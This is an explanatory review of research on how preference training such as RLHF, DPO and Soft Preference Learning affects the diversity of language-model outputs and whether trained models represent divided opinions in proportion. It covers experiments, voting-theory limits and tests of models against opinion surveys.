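Token scaling makes "cut taxes" the most common answer, although the original model preferred "raise wages". Whole-answer scaling keeps the original order. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general reason in a short proof. Token scaling divides each answer by its own product of rescaling factors, one per token, while whole-answer scaling divides every answer by the same constant. Here the second word has a factor of √0.7 + √0.3, or 1.38, after "raise" and a factor of 1 after "cut". *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature with token scaling can even make complete outputs more varied over part of the range, which cannot happen with whole-answer scaling.

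Whole-answer scaling is hard to compute exactly because the normalizing constant is a sum over every possible string. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) approximates the scaling by fine-tuning a model on a range of temperatures. Karan and Du scale whole answers without training, by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and accepting or rejecting each change, which takes extra computation for every reply. SPL builds the scaling into preference training and then samples as usual.

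Slocum and colleagues consider the preserved order an important advantage, since the answers people like best stay the most likely. But a great many bad answers can still outweigh a few good ones in total probability. Suppose that at each step five suitable tokens share nearly all the probability, while each of 50,000 unsuitable ones has a chance of one in 100 million. An unsuitable token then appears about once in 2,000 steps at temperature 1, once in 120 at 1.2, once in 17 at 1.4, and more than two thirds of the time at 2. If every step had these probabilities regardless of the earlier tokens, the rescaling factors would be equal and the two methods would be identical, so whole-answer scaling would produce just as much nonsense.

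Whole-answer scaling could do worse with real text. In the example above, it increased the share of answers beginning with "raise" from 60 to 63 percent, because that opening has two continuations, while token scaling cut the share to 55 percent. Karan and Du describe the reverse effect at temperatures below 1, where whole-answer scaling favours openings with a few very likely continuations. Above 1, it favours openings with many unlikely continuations, and a garbled phrase is such an opening. The ideal SPL policy at a high global temperature should therefore produce less coherent text than token scaling does, but the experiments found the opposite.

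### The experiments on Mistral-7B

In the first experiment, on ordinary chat, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on HH-RLHF for 5,000 steps with eight comparisons per step. They held β at 0.1 and trained SPL models at eight global temperatures from 1 to 11. For comparison, they sampled from the DPO model at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and at higher temperatures with three common filters that discard unlikely tokens.

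They measured quality in three ways: win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical queries; the score of a separately trained reward model; and cross-entropy with the starting model. To measure diversity, they drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, computed how far apart the answers lay in an embedding space (a numerical map of meaning), and asked GPT-4o mini to rate how much the answers disagreed and how much their content varied. SPL offered a better trade-off than plain token temperature in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and it also beat the filtered versions in six.

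In two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept reusing the same name and family relationship. At a token temperature of 1.4, its stories were more varied, but some broke down into fragments of code and foreign characters. SPL at a global temperature of 2 varied the names and relatives, and its stories stayed readable, though odd in places. Quality fell as the global temperature rose, but most of the output was not nonsense even at the highest settings.

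This coherence probably comes more from the training method than from the optimum. The SPL loss includes only the answers in the dataset, which are fluent, so it doesn't directly raise the probability of gibberish. The model also starts out fluent and trains briefly. So its sensible answers can become more varied without the model getting close to the optimal policy, where the probabilities of countless bad strings would add up to a meaningful share.

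For the second experiment, on mathematics problems, Slocum and colleagues took a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on conversations and trained it for one pass on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. They followed the training recipe of Zephyr, an open model, but raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, which improved problem-solving considerably. They then sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 200 from the harder MATH dataset. "Best-of-128" is the chance that at least one of the 128 solutions is right, with no reward model choosing among them. Hard GSM8K problems are those that a similar model needed more than 64 attempts to solve, and hard MATH problems are those at the dataset's top difficulty level.

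| Best-of-128 | GSM8K medium | GSM8K hard | MATH medium | MATH hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.3% | 48.8% | 69.1% | 28.0% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 80.2% | 54.1% | 62.7% | 30.6% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.2 | 63.9% | 21.7% | 46.9% | 21.3% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.1 | 81.1% | 58.3% | 62.0% | 29.2% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.2 | 74.4% | 43.1% | 67.0% | 31.9% |

DPO performs best on medium problems, and SPL performs best on hard ones at the right temperature, which differs between the two datasets. At a temperature of 1.2, SPL has the best result on hard MATH but scores below plain DPO on hard GSM8K. SPL leads token temperature on hard MATH by 1.3 points, which would be fewer than three problems in 200. When Slocum and colleagues added *min-p* sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the most likely one, DPO did better on hard GSM8K and SPL did better on hard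 MATH.

Variety helps with hard problems because small gains in the success rate add up over many attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, at least one of 128 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^128. Raising s from 0.5 to 1 percent raises this probability from 47 to 72 percent, while lowering s from 10 to 5 percent on an easier problem barely changes it. A more varied model can therefore be less accurate on easy problems and still solve more in total. It also wastes fewer attempts, since 30 to 40 percent of the DPO model's 128 solutions repeated earlier ones. With a single attempt, however, DPO matched or beat SPL at every difficulty level.

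None of this requires the policy to be close to proportional. At global temperatures of 1.1 and 1.2, τ is 0.11 and 0.12, and the ideal policy would still give the majority answer about 97% of the time after a 60–40 vote.

The third experiment tested *calibration*, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that gives its chosen option 70 percent on many questions should be right on about 70 percent of them. Slocum and colleagues prompted the models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, using MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. DPO made the model more overconfident than it was before preference training. Raising the global temperature reversed this and eventually made calibration better than the original model's, with similar accuracy. But token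 temperature and whole-answer temperature are the same operation for a one-letter answer, so sampling the DPO model at a higher temperature might have worked as well, and the experiment did not include that comparison.

The last experiment was the most relevant to divided opinion. Each model wrote 32 free-form replies to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test, an online questionnaire about economic and social attitudes. GPT-4o mini rated each reply from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). On the median statement, ratings varied about equally for SPL at a global temperature of 2 and DPO at a token temperature of 1.4, and more for both than for plain DPO. However, the DPO replies at 1.4 were partly gibberish, and GPT-4o mini rated at least one such reply as strong agreement, so some of the variation may not reflect differences in opinion. The SPL replies were coherent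 by comparison, although one attributes a barely intelligible sentence to the philosopher Frantz Fanon.

A model can also produce a wide spread of ratings in the wrong proportions. If 90 percent of people agree with a statement, a model that agrees half the time has a wider spread than one that agrees 90 percent of the time. No experiment in the paper compared how often a model expresses each view with the known share of people who hold it, so the claim in its conclusion that SPL models can represent viewpoints proportionately rests on the formula. The chat experiment included a model at a global temperature of 11, just past the value that should give proportional results in theory, but it measured only variety and quality.

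### Sharpening as noise removal

Slocum and colleagues found that SPL works best between τ = β and τ = 1, and suggested rating noise as one possible reason. If everyone would prefer the better of two answers on reflection, but 30 percent of votes are mistakes, a proportional policy would give the worse answer 30 percent of the time. Sharpening the policy to τ = 0.12 reduces that to less than one reply in a thousand.

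This is plausible for mathematics, where problems have right answers, but it is a weaker defence of sharpening in general, because sharpening removes genuine dissent along with error. *Diverging Preferences* traces most disagreement in the datasets it examines to underspecified tasks and differing tastes in style, and challenges the assumption that disagreement is just noise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* adds evidence that models mispredict the preferences of minority raters even where they predict the majority's well, which would not happen if dissenting votes were random.

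The lost quality could also come from flattening the starting model, and the experiments can't separate this from the effect of noise in the ratings. With β fixed at 0.1, raising τ both softens the votes, through the exponent 1/τ, and flattens the starting model, through β/τ. Softening the votes would let rating noise do harm, and flattening the model would make its answers less fluent. Ordinary DPO at β = 1 would have been a useful comparison, because it uses the votes unchanged and doesn't flatten the starting model. If its answers were good, rating noise would not be the main problem.

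### Later tests

Omura and colleagues tested the same loss under the name H-DPO, but mostly to lower entropy rather than raise it. Their α is τ/β, and they varied it from 0.8 to 1.2, also with a Mistral-7B model, UltraFeedback and the Zephyr recipe. They argue that the usual KL penalty can leave a policy too spread out, putting probability on poor answers that lie between the starting model's good ones. Slightly lowering entropy improved the average score on all four of their benchmarks. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 26.4 percent with DPO to 28.8 percent at α = 0.9, although the uncertainty is about as large as the gain. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it rose from 28.8 to 30.7 percent at α = 0.95.

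This is mostly consistent with the GSM8K result above, because Omura and colleagues used the whole benchmark, and Slocum and colleagues also found that extra entropy hurts on easy and medium problems. On HumanEval, more entropy (α = 1.1) did help once the number of attempts passed 100. In the H-DPO experiments, which also varied the token temperature at sampling time, DPO usually did best on GSM8K at about 0.5. Slocum and colleagues did not try temperatures below 1, so part of what they attribute to training may depend on how they sampled.

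Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) report an independent test on four newer models in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. They trained the models on UltraFeedback and sampled 16 answers to each question in MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Each cell below gives a diversity score, averaged over vocabulary, meaning and syntax, followed by GPT-4o's quality rating.

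| Model | RLHF | SPL | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

SPL increased diversity with little loss of quality on the two Qwen models and a clear loss on the smaller Llama. On Llama-3.1-8B, it did worse than RLHF on both diversity and quality. Pan and colleagues attribute this to separating entropy from cross-entropy, which they think removes a joint constraint that the KL penalty provides.

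The paper's own method, QEMPO-KL, undermines this explanation. It starts from a different problem, maximising entropy while keeping reward and KL divergence within limits. But its loss multiplies log π(y) by 0.004 and log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) by 0.01, which add up to 0.014 · log π(y) − 0.01 · log π_ref(y). This is exactly SPL with τ = 0.014 and β = 0.01, a global temperature of 1.4. The last two columns therefore show one method at two settings, and the separation itself can't be why one of them failed on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper lists no settings for its SPL runs, so the cause remains unclear. The QEMPO-KL column is also a second, more favourable test of SPL, with more diversity than RLHF on all four models, better quality on the Qwen models and worse quality on the Llamas. It doesn't test proportionality, because at τ = 0.014 even a 51–49 vote would produce a 95–5 policy.

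Pan and colleagues also tried QEMPO-KL in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the model learns from answers it writes itself. Entropy sometimes grew uncontrollably and the reward collapsed. This supports the suspicion that SPL's coherence depends on training with a fixed set of fluent answers. They stabilised training by applying the loss term that encourages entropy only when the model's answers were correct, but answers to a question such as how best to reduce inequality can't be checked in this way.

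SPL may be unable to restore some of the missing diversity. According to the SPL paper's conference slides, models fine-tuned only on written answers do not lose diversity. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites newer evidence that some model families lose most of their diversity in this supervised step and others during DPO. SPL takes the fine-tuned model as its reference policy and can flatten that model's probabilities, but if fine-tuning has nearly eliminated a view, flattening does not distinguish that view from strings that are rare because they make no sense.

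## Recovering population shares from pairwise votes

A proportional policy requires the fraction of people who rank each answer first, and pairwise comparisons may not contain that information. Preference matching and Soft Preference Learning both start from the fitted rewards. With three or more answers, these rewards match the population shares only under the Plackett–Luce model.

### Random dictatorship

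The exactly proportional policy is random dictatorship, a lottery that picks one person uniformly at random and adopts that person's first choice.

The rule resists strategic voting because a ballot matters only if the lottery draws it, and then its top answer wins, so nobody gains by naming anything but their true favourite. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, a lottery rule must be a random dictatorship if it gives no voter a reason to cast a false ballot and never picks an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, though some voters may have a better chance of being drawn than others. RLHF has no such protection. In the example with five voters and three colours, false ballots raised blue from 4.5 to 93 percent.

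### Different populations, identical votes

Suppose half of one population ranks three answers a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair of answers splits 50–50 in both populations. Random dictatorship would choose a and c half the time each in the first population, and each of the three answers a third of the time in the second. A method that uses only the vote on each pair must produce the same policy for both populations, so it can't match random dictatorship in both.

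Kim and colleagues prove the point with a less symmetrical pair of populations. In one, a third of people hold each of the rankings a-b-c, b-a-c and c-a-b. In the other, two thirds hold a-b-c and one third hold c-b-a. Both populations prefer a to b, a to c and b to c by two to one, but a is the first choice of one third of people in the first population and two thirds in the second. Collecting more pairwise votes would not help tell the populations apart, because the two-to-one margins are already exact.

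The Plackett–Luce assumption selects one set of population shares without evidence that they are the true ones. Given these votes, a preference-matching policy produces a, b and c about 50, 31 and 19 percent of the time, regardless of which population cast them.

Proportionality is also less demanding because population shares depend only on what each person ranks first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward people would get from an answer, since that depends on how strongly each person feels.

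### The worst result as an upper limit

Pairwise votes do limit what the shares can be. People who rank an answer first vote for it in every comparison, so its vote can never fall below its population share. An answer that gets only 30 percent against some rival therefore has a share of at most 30 percent. Kim and colleagues write this limit as

u_i = the smallest value of P(y_i beats y) over all rivals y

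and give each answer a probability in proportion to it:

π(y_i) = u_i / (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_M)

where M is the number of answers.

In the five-voter example, blue gets 60 percent against both of its rivals, so its limit is 0.6. Red beats green unanimously but gets 40 percent against blue, so its limit is 0.4. Green gets nothing against red, so its limit is 0. The limits add up to 1. The shares also add up to 1, and none can exceed its limit, so each share must equal its limit. The policy gives blue 60 percent, red 40 percent and green nothing, which is exactly proportional. The same happens whenever all but two of the answers lose unanimously to some rival.

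Applying the rule to the inequality survey requires knowing how people rank the answers below their favourite. Under Plackett–Luce, a higher minimum wage gets its lowest vote share against education and job training, at 55/75, or 73 percent. The other three answers get their lowest shares against the minimum wage, at 27, 21 and 15 percent. These four limits add up to 137 percent, and dividing each by that total gives a policy of 54, 19, 16 and 11 percent, close to the population shares of 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent.

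Other second choices give a worse match. Suppose everyone who does not rank a higher minimum wage first ranks it last, and everyone who does not rank education first ranks it second. The population shares are the same as before, but education now gets 45 percent against the minimum wage and does even better against the rest. Its limit rises to 0.45, and the rule gives it 36 percent of replies, nearly twice its population share.

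The table compares the rule with RLHF, using an even starting model and β = 0.1. The last column shows the proportionality level, ρ, which is the smallest ratio of an answer's probability under the rule's policy to its population share.

| Example | Population shares (%) | RLHF (%) | Kim and colleagues' rule (%) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five voters: blue, red, green | 60 / 40 / 0 | 4.5 / 95.5 / 0 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 1 |
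| Inequality survey, Plackett–Luce | 55 / 20 / 15 / 10 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 54 / 19 / 16 / 11 | 0.97 |
| Inequality survey, education as common second choice | 55 / 20 / 15 / 10 | 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 44 / 36 / 12 / 8 | 0.80 |
| 23 ballots: A, B, C | 35 / 39 / 26 | 3 / 35 / 62 | 28 / 38 / 34 | 0.79 |

The rule still favours compromises, as the last two rows show, but far less than RLHF does. Adding an answer that everyone ranks below the same existing answer also leaves the result unchanged, because anyone who prefers y to the existing answer also prefers y to the new one, so no limit changes. Red and blue therefore get 40 and 60 percent whether or not raters see green, whereas under RLHF the presence of green determined which of them won.

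Duplicates are a bigger problem. Suppose raters see blue in four equivalent wordings. Each wording splits the vote 50–50 with the others, so each has a limit of 0.5, and together they get 2.0 out of 2.4, or 83 percent. Free text makes this worse because a single strong rival determines each limit, and almost any paragraph has an improved version that nearly everyone would prefer, which would push its limit close to zero. The rule makes most sense for a short list of distinct views, if someone decides beforehand which texts express which view.

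### How far the policy can miss

Since no share exceeds its limit, the rule's proportionality level is at least 1/(u_1 + … + u_M). A developer can calculate this bound from the votes alone. In the survey under Plackett–Luce, the bound is 0.73 and the actual level is 0.97.

The guarantee can also be exact. In the two populations with two-to-one votes, the limits for a, b and c are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the policy gives them 50, 25 and 25 percent, and the guaranteed level is 0.75. The rule achieves exactly that level in both populations. In the first, b gets 25 percent instead of 33, and in the second, a gets 50 percent instead of 67. No policy could do better in both, because a level of ρ would require at least 2ρ/3 for a and ρ/3 each for b and c, which adds up to more than 1 if ρ is above 0.75.

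Kim and colleagues prove that, with M answers, no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee a level above 2/M for every population. If every pair of answers splits 50–50, any policy gives some answer a probability of at most 1/M, and that answer could be the favourite of half the public and the last choice of the other half. The level is then at most (1/M)/(1/2), or 2/M, which falls from 0.67 for three answers to 0.2 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred.

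Their rule always reaches this bound. An answer's limit is at most its share of the vote against any given rival, and the rival's limit is at most the remaining share, so any two limits add up to at most 1. All M limits therefore add up to at most M/2, which guarantees a level of at least 2/M. The guaranteed level is typically higher. When Kim and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose rankings of 20 answers varied randomly around a common order, it averaged 0.34, compared with a worst case of 0.1.

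### What a group can gain by lying

The rule is not fully strategy-proof, but it does limit what a group can gain. Consider the people who rank one answer first, a share w of the population. Their best tactic is to keep that answer on top of their ballots and to push the other answers' limits down. If everyone else votes honestly, those limits cannot fall below the other answers' true shares, which add up to 1 − w. An answer with limit u therefore gets at most

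u / (u + 1 − w)

which is never more than (1 + w)/2. A group of 40 percent can never push its favourite above 70 percent, and if the answer's limit is also 0.4, lying can never get it more than the 40 percent that a proportional policy would give it.

In the five-voter example, neither side can gain, because honest voting already gives each colour its full share. If blue's supporters try the trick that worked under RLHF and pretend to prefer green to red, green's limit rises from 0 to 0.4, red's stays at 0.4, and blue's probability falls from 60 to 43 percent.

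### Trading proportionality for majority rule

A proportional policy cannot also be Condorcet-consistent. With an 80–20 vote, always choosing the Condorcet winner means giving the majority's answer every time, so the minority's answer gets none of its 20 percent and the level is zero. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter that lets developers choose a point in between:

π(y_i) ∝ u_i · exp(κ · u_i)

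They write κ as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. At κ = 0 this is the original rule. As κ grows, the answer with the highest limit takes over. A Condorcet winner always has the highest limit, because it gets more than half of the votes against every rival and holds each of them below half. With two answers, the policy gives the majority's answer this often:

| Vote | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 10 | κ = 100 |
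|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 52% | 56% | 88% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 65% | 92% | over 99.9999% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 88% | 99.9% | over 99.9999% |

The policy's odds are the vote's odds times exp(κ(2p − 1)). Nash learning with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of an even starting model by the same exponential factor, with κ = 1/(2β), so a penalty of β = 0.1 corresponds to κ = 5. The formula here starts from the proportional policy instead, so a small κ keeps the policy near the population shares, whereas a strong penalty in Nash learning keeps the policy near the starting model.

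### Films, colours and chat

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule without a language model, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. They drew 100,000 comparisons at random, calculated policies from them, and repeated this 50 times. RLHF and Nash learning, both without a KL penalty, chose films that people preferred to a random pick 78 and 77 percent of the time, respectively, but both had a proportionality level of zero. The rule with κ = 0 chose films that people preferred 60 percent of the time and had a proportionality level of 0.49. Raising κ moved its results steadily towards those of RLHF.

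The limits in this test averaged 0.19, nearly four times the average share of 0.05 for 20 films, although Kim and colleagues take the 0.19 average as a sign that the limits are reasonably tight. The limits add up to about 3.8, which guarantees a level of only 0.26. The policy did better than that because overestimating every share by a similar factor does no harm.

By voting tactically, a single group raised the probability of its favourite answer by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the rule with κ = 1.

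Language models need an extra step because nobody can compare an answer with every possible rival. A *selector* takes a prompt and an answer and proposes the rival most likely to beat that answer. Training lowers the probability the selector gives to rivals that lost to the answer in the data. The estimated vote against the proposed rival serves as the answer's limit. A second phase trains the policy to copy the probabilities that follow from the rule.

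Copying a target in this way avoids the exponent 1/β. The method still penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, but the effect is mild. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the optimum is a weighted geometric average of the target (weight 10/11) and the starting model (weight 1/11). If the target is 80–20 and the starting model is evenly split, the result is 78–22, whereas RLHF with the same coefficient would give the majority answer 99.9999 percent.

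The first language-model test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ten questions that all ask for a favourite colour. A thousand simulated people ranked ten colours, and their rankings produced 10,000 comparisons. In this test, the win rate is measured against the untrained model.

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, κ = 0 | 0.62 | 0.088 |
| Rule, κ = 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.024 |
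| Rule, κ = 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.018 |
| Rule, κ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.0003 |
| DPO | 0.86 | 0.0000 |

The measured levels are in the predicted order, but they fall too sharply to fit well with Kim and colleagues' reading of the table as confirmation that κ controls the trade-off. At κ = 0.0001, the exponential factor lies between 1 and 1.0001, so the ideal policy is practically the same as at κ = 0, yet the measured level fell by almost three quarters. Raising κ from 0 to 1 can lower the ideal level by a factor of at most 2.7, but the measured level fell by a factor of about 300. Errors in estimating the limits or differences between training runs must account for most of these drops.

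A level of 0.088 is also low in absolute terms. A model that picked one of the ten colours uniformly at random would score at least 0.1 whatever people preferred, and the rule guarantees at least 0.2 when the votes are known exactly. One likely cause is too little data. Ten thousand comparisons over ten questions and 45 pairs of colours leave about 22 for each pair on each question, compared with more than 500 per pair in the film test. An answer whose true limit is 0.1 has about a one-in-ten chance of winning none of 22 votes, and its estimated limit is then zero. In this experiment the method beat DPO on proportionality, but the trained model was still far from proportional.

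The second test used Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,000 instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote two replies to each, one simple enough for a schoolchild and one that only a specialist with a PhD could follow. A separate version paired a friendly reply with an unfriendly one. Simulated evaluators split 80–20 between the two kinds of reply, and each prompt got a single vote. The rule should in theory be exactly proportional when there are two kinds of answer, but its level was 0.14 for expertise and 0.50 for style, compared with 0.13 and 0.38 for DPO. If the minority's preferred kind was the under-produced one, as the high win rates suggest, the rule produced it about 3 percent of the time for expertise and 10 percent for style, instead of 20 percent. DPO produced it about 3 and 8 percent of the time.

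With this test's KL coefficient of 0.01, the optimal policy would almost never give the minority's answer. After one pass through the data, the DPO-trained model still seems to have given it several percent of the time. However, GPT-4.1 also sorted the replies into the two kinds, and its mistakes would make a rare kind look more common than it was.

### Asking each person more

Asking the same person a different second question can show how that person's preferences are related, which pairwise votes leave out. With three answers, it is enough to ask each person to compare a with b and then a with c. People who choose a both times rank it first. They make up half of the population that splits between a-b-c and c-b-a, and a third of the population that holds all six rankings equally, so their share distinguishes the two populations. Saravanan and colleagues also ask a second question, but they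 repeat the first one to test whether a preference is stable.

Careless votes would distort the count, but the distortion would be detectable. If everyone voted by coin toss, only a quarter would choose a twice, and the same would be true of b and c, so the three measured shares would add up to 75 percent instead of 100.

Finding one person's favourite among M answers takes M − 1 comparisons. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that two comparisons per person can be enough if preferences have a simple structure. They represent each answer as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each person as a direction in the same space. How much a person likes an answer is the inner product of the two, so each comparison shows which side of a plane the person's direction lies on.

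With one comparison per person, a researcher can learn what fraction of people lie on each side of any plane. That reveals the average direction but not the spread. If half of the people point in one direction and half in the opposite direction, every comparison splits 50–50, so the votes don't reveal which two directions those are. With two comparisons per person, the researcher also learns what fraction lies on a given side of both planes, and Ge and colleagues prove that this determines the whole distribution of people. A single question per person can also determine the distribution if it asks whether the person strongly prefers one answer, for almost any definition of "strongly". The researcher could then calculate population shares for any list of answers, including answers that no rater has seen.

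The theorem assumes that preferences are linear in the embedding, that researchers can write a pair of answers that differ in any direction they choose, and that they have unlimited data. Researchers can estimate the average and spread of preferences fairly efficiently from a finite sample, but population shares depend on exactly where one group of voters ends and the next begins, so estimating them would probably take far more voters.

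Another option is to show each person three answers and ask for the best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that these choices can reveal correlated preferences, where people who like one answer also tend to like another, and that pairwise comparisons cannot. Suppose 60 percent of people like a and b about equally and prefer both to c, and the other 40 percent prefer c. Then a and b split 50–50, and each beats c by 60–40. A Bradley–Terry model fits these votes perfectly and, under Plackett–Luce, implies shares of 37.5, 37.5 and 25 percent. Asking people to choose the best of the three would give the true shares of 30, 30 and 40 percent.

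Developers already collect some of this information and then discard it. The rankings that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT all included a first choice, but OpenAI trained on the pairs. Keeping the first choices would help but would not be enough to estimate population shares, because raters chose among only a handful of sampled answers and each prompt would need many raters.

### Many reward models instead of one

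Another approach matches the public's pairwise votes without knowing the population shares. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the fraction of people who prefer it. Each reward model is used to train a separate policy, and for each reply the system picks one of these policies at random, according to the weights.

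This is random dictatorship with reward models as the voters, and it makes the exponent harmless. After an 80–20 vote, reward models with 80 percent of the weight score the majority's answer higher, and the rest score the minority's answer higher. If each policy gives its reward model's higher-scoring answer 98 percent of the time, the mixture gives the majority's answer 79 percent of the time, and sharper policies bring that figure closer to 80 percent.

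With three or more answers, pairwise votes can again fail to determine the first-choice shares, as the paper acknowledges. Two equally weighted reward models that rank the answers a-b-c and c-b-a are perfectly calibrated for a public that holds all six rankings equally, yet their policies would never give b, which a third of that public ranks first. In the five-voter example, however, the votes allow only one set of first-choice shares, so any perfectly calibrated set of reward models would produce 60, 40 and 0 percent.

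A small set of reward models can be fairly accurate. If k people are drawn at random, the share of them who prefer an answer estimates the population's share with a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k). For eight people that is 0.031, or a typical error of up to 18 percentage points. The paper proves that the number of reward models needed grows only in inverse proportion to the error allowed. It also shows that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt. The practical method therefore adds models one at a time, training each on the errors left by the earlier ones.

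The experiments used sets of eight reward models built from Llama-3-8B on four datasets with several raters per comparison. Two to four models together were better calibrated than any single model that only picks a winner for each pair, and the gains tapered off after about six. This is a weak baseline, because a single ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts percentages and could in principle match every vote fraction. Unlike that model, a set provides separate policies that disagree with one another. The models' rankings of 100 continuations for each of 50 prompts did differ, though least on the dataset of Reddit summaries. The experiments used the top-ranked continuations as a stand-in for trained policies, so they do not show how closely a mixture of real policies would match the population.

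A small set of reward models also limits whose views can appear. The paper proves that developers can remove reward models with extreme preferences while only slightly worsening average calibration, which is useful for excluding harmful views. But leaving out a view held by 3 percent of people also adds little to the average error, so a well-calibrated set might omit it.

### Representative panels

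All of these methods reproduce the opinions of whoever votes, and paid or volunteer raters seldom resemble the public. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, address this with sortition, which citizens' assemblies use to select a panel by lottery, subject to quotas that make it resemble the population. Their method, DemPO, has two versions. *Hard Panel* draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. *Soft Panel* keeps every rater and weights each by the probability that the lottery would select them. Both give each panel member's comparisons a fixed total weight, so that prolific raters don't count for more.

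The weights go into the ordinary DPO loss. Repeating the two-answer proof with weighted votes replaces p by the weighted share, and the rest of the formula stays the same:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (weighted p)^(1/β)

Suppose the public consists of two equally large groups, and 70 percent of the first and 40 percent of the second prefer y. Overall, 55 percent prefer it. If only a fifth of the raters come from the first group, the raw vote for y is 46 percent. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.1, unweighted training produces a policy that gives y 17 percent of the time. Weighting the raters to match the population restores the vote to 55 percent, and the policy then gives y 88 percent of the time. The policy now favors the majority answer, but it is 33 points above the true share, only slightly closer than the unweighted policy, which was 38 points below. At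 β = 0.01, the correction changes the policy from almost never giving y to almost always giving it.

Sana and colleagues tested their method with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on PRISM, a dataset of conversations that records raters' demographics. They set quotas for seven characteristics, including age, education and religion, to match US adults. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members, some of whom lived in other countries. Each quota covers only one characteristic, so a panel could have the right numbers of young people and of graduates but too few young graduates.

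The evaluation used 75 principles that a representative American panel had drawn up for an earlier project. Hard Panel came first under all six ways of combining the judgements, Soft Panel beat unweighted training, and the differences grew with model size. These results are compatible with strong majority amplification, because the evaluation measures how well a model's replies follow principles that a representative group endorsed, not how often the model expresses each side of a disputed question.

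Hard Panel's advantage over Soft Panel is a little surprising, because Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel objective is the average of the Hard Panel objective over all panels the lottery could draw. They trained on a single panel, which may have been a lucky draw, and they note that training can also move the model further in one version than in the other.

A small β also magnifies the sampling error of a small panel. If all 145 members voted on a question that splits the public evenly, the standard error would be about 4 points. At β = 0.1, a panel that happened to vote 54–46 would produce a policy that gives the majority's answer about 83 percent of the time. With two answers, Kim and colleagues' rule would instead produce a policy that follows the panel's 54–46 split. A developer can combine this rule with weighting by calculating the limits u_i from weighted votes.

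## Tests of trained models against opinion surveys

The two-answer theorem predicts that a model trained at the usual settings will give the majority's answer nearly every time. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), an early and influential comparison of real models with public opinion, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Each poll typically had thousands of respondents, so the researchers knew how opinion split across the United States and within each of 60 demographic groups.

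Santurkar and colleagues took the probabilities that each model gave to the option letters "A", "B" and so on as its next token, left out the refusal option, and scaled the rest to sum to one. They compared the result with the poll responses using the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. Moving probability from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" adds less to the distance than moving the same amount to "not at all". Their alignment score is 1 − distance/(N − 1), where N is the number of options, so a perfect match scores 1.

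OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, typically gave a single option more than 99 percent of the probability, even when people were divided. On contentious topics, its answers matched the most common views of liberals and moderates. For example, it chose the answer approving of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time. Its alignment score was 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people, whereas the scores of davinci, an OpenAI model trained without RLHF, ranged only from 0.77 to 0.79 across the ideological groups. AI21's tuned model behaved much like its untuned ones, so human feedback does not always have this effect.

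*Position* (2025), a position paper on the limits of RLHF, states that RLHF models give majority opinions a probability above 99 percent. If this refers to text-davinci-003, the claim goes beyond the evidence. The 99 percent was for the model's most probable answer, which Santurkar and colleagues matched to the most common view among liberals and moderates, not among the public as a whole.

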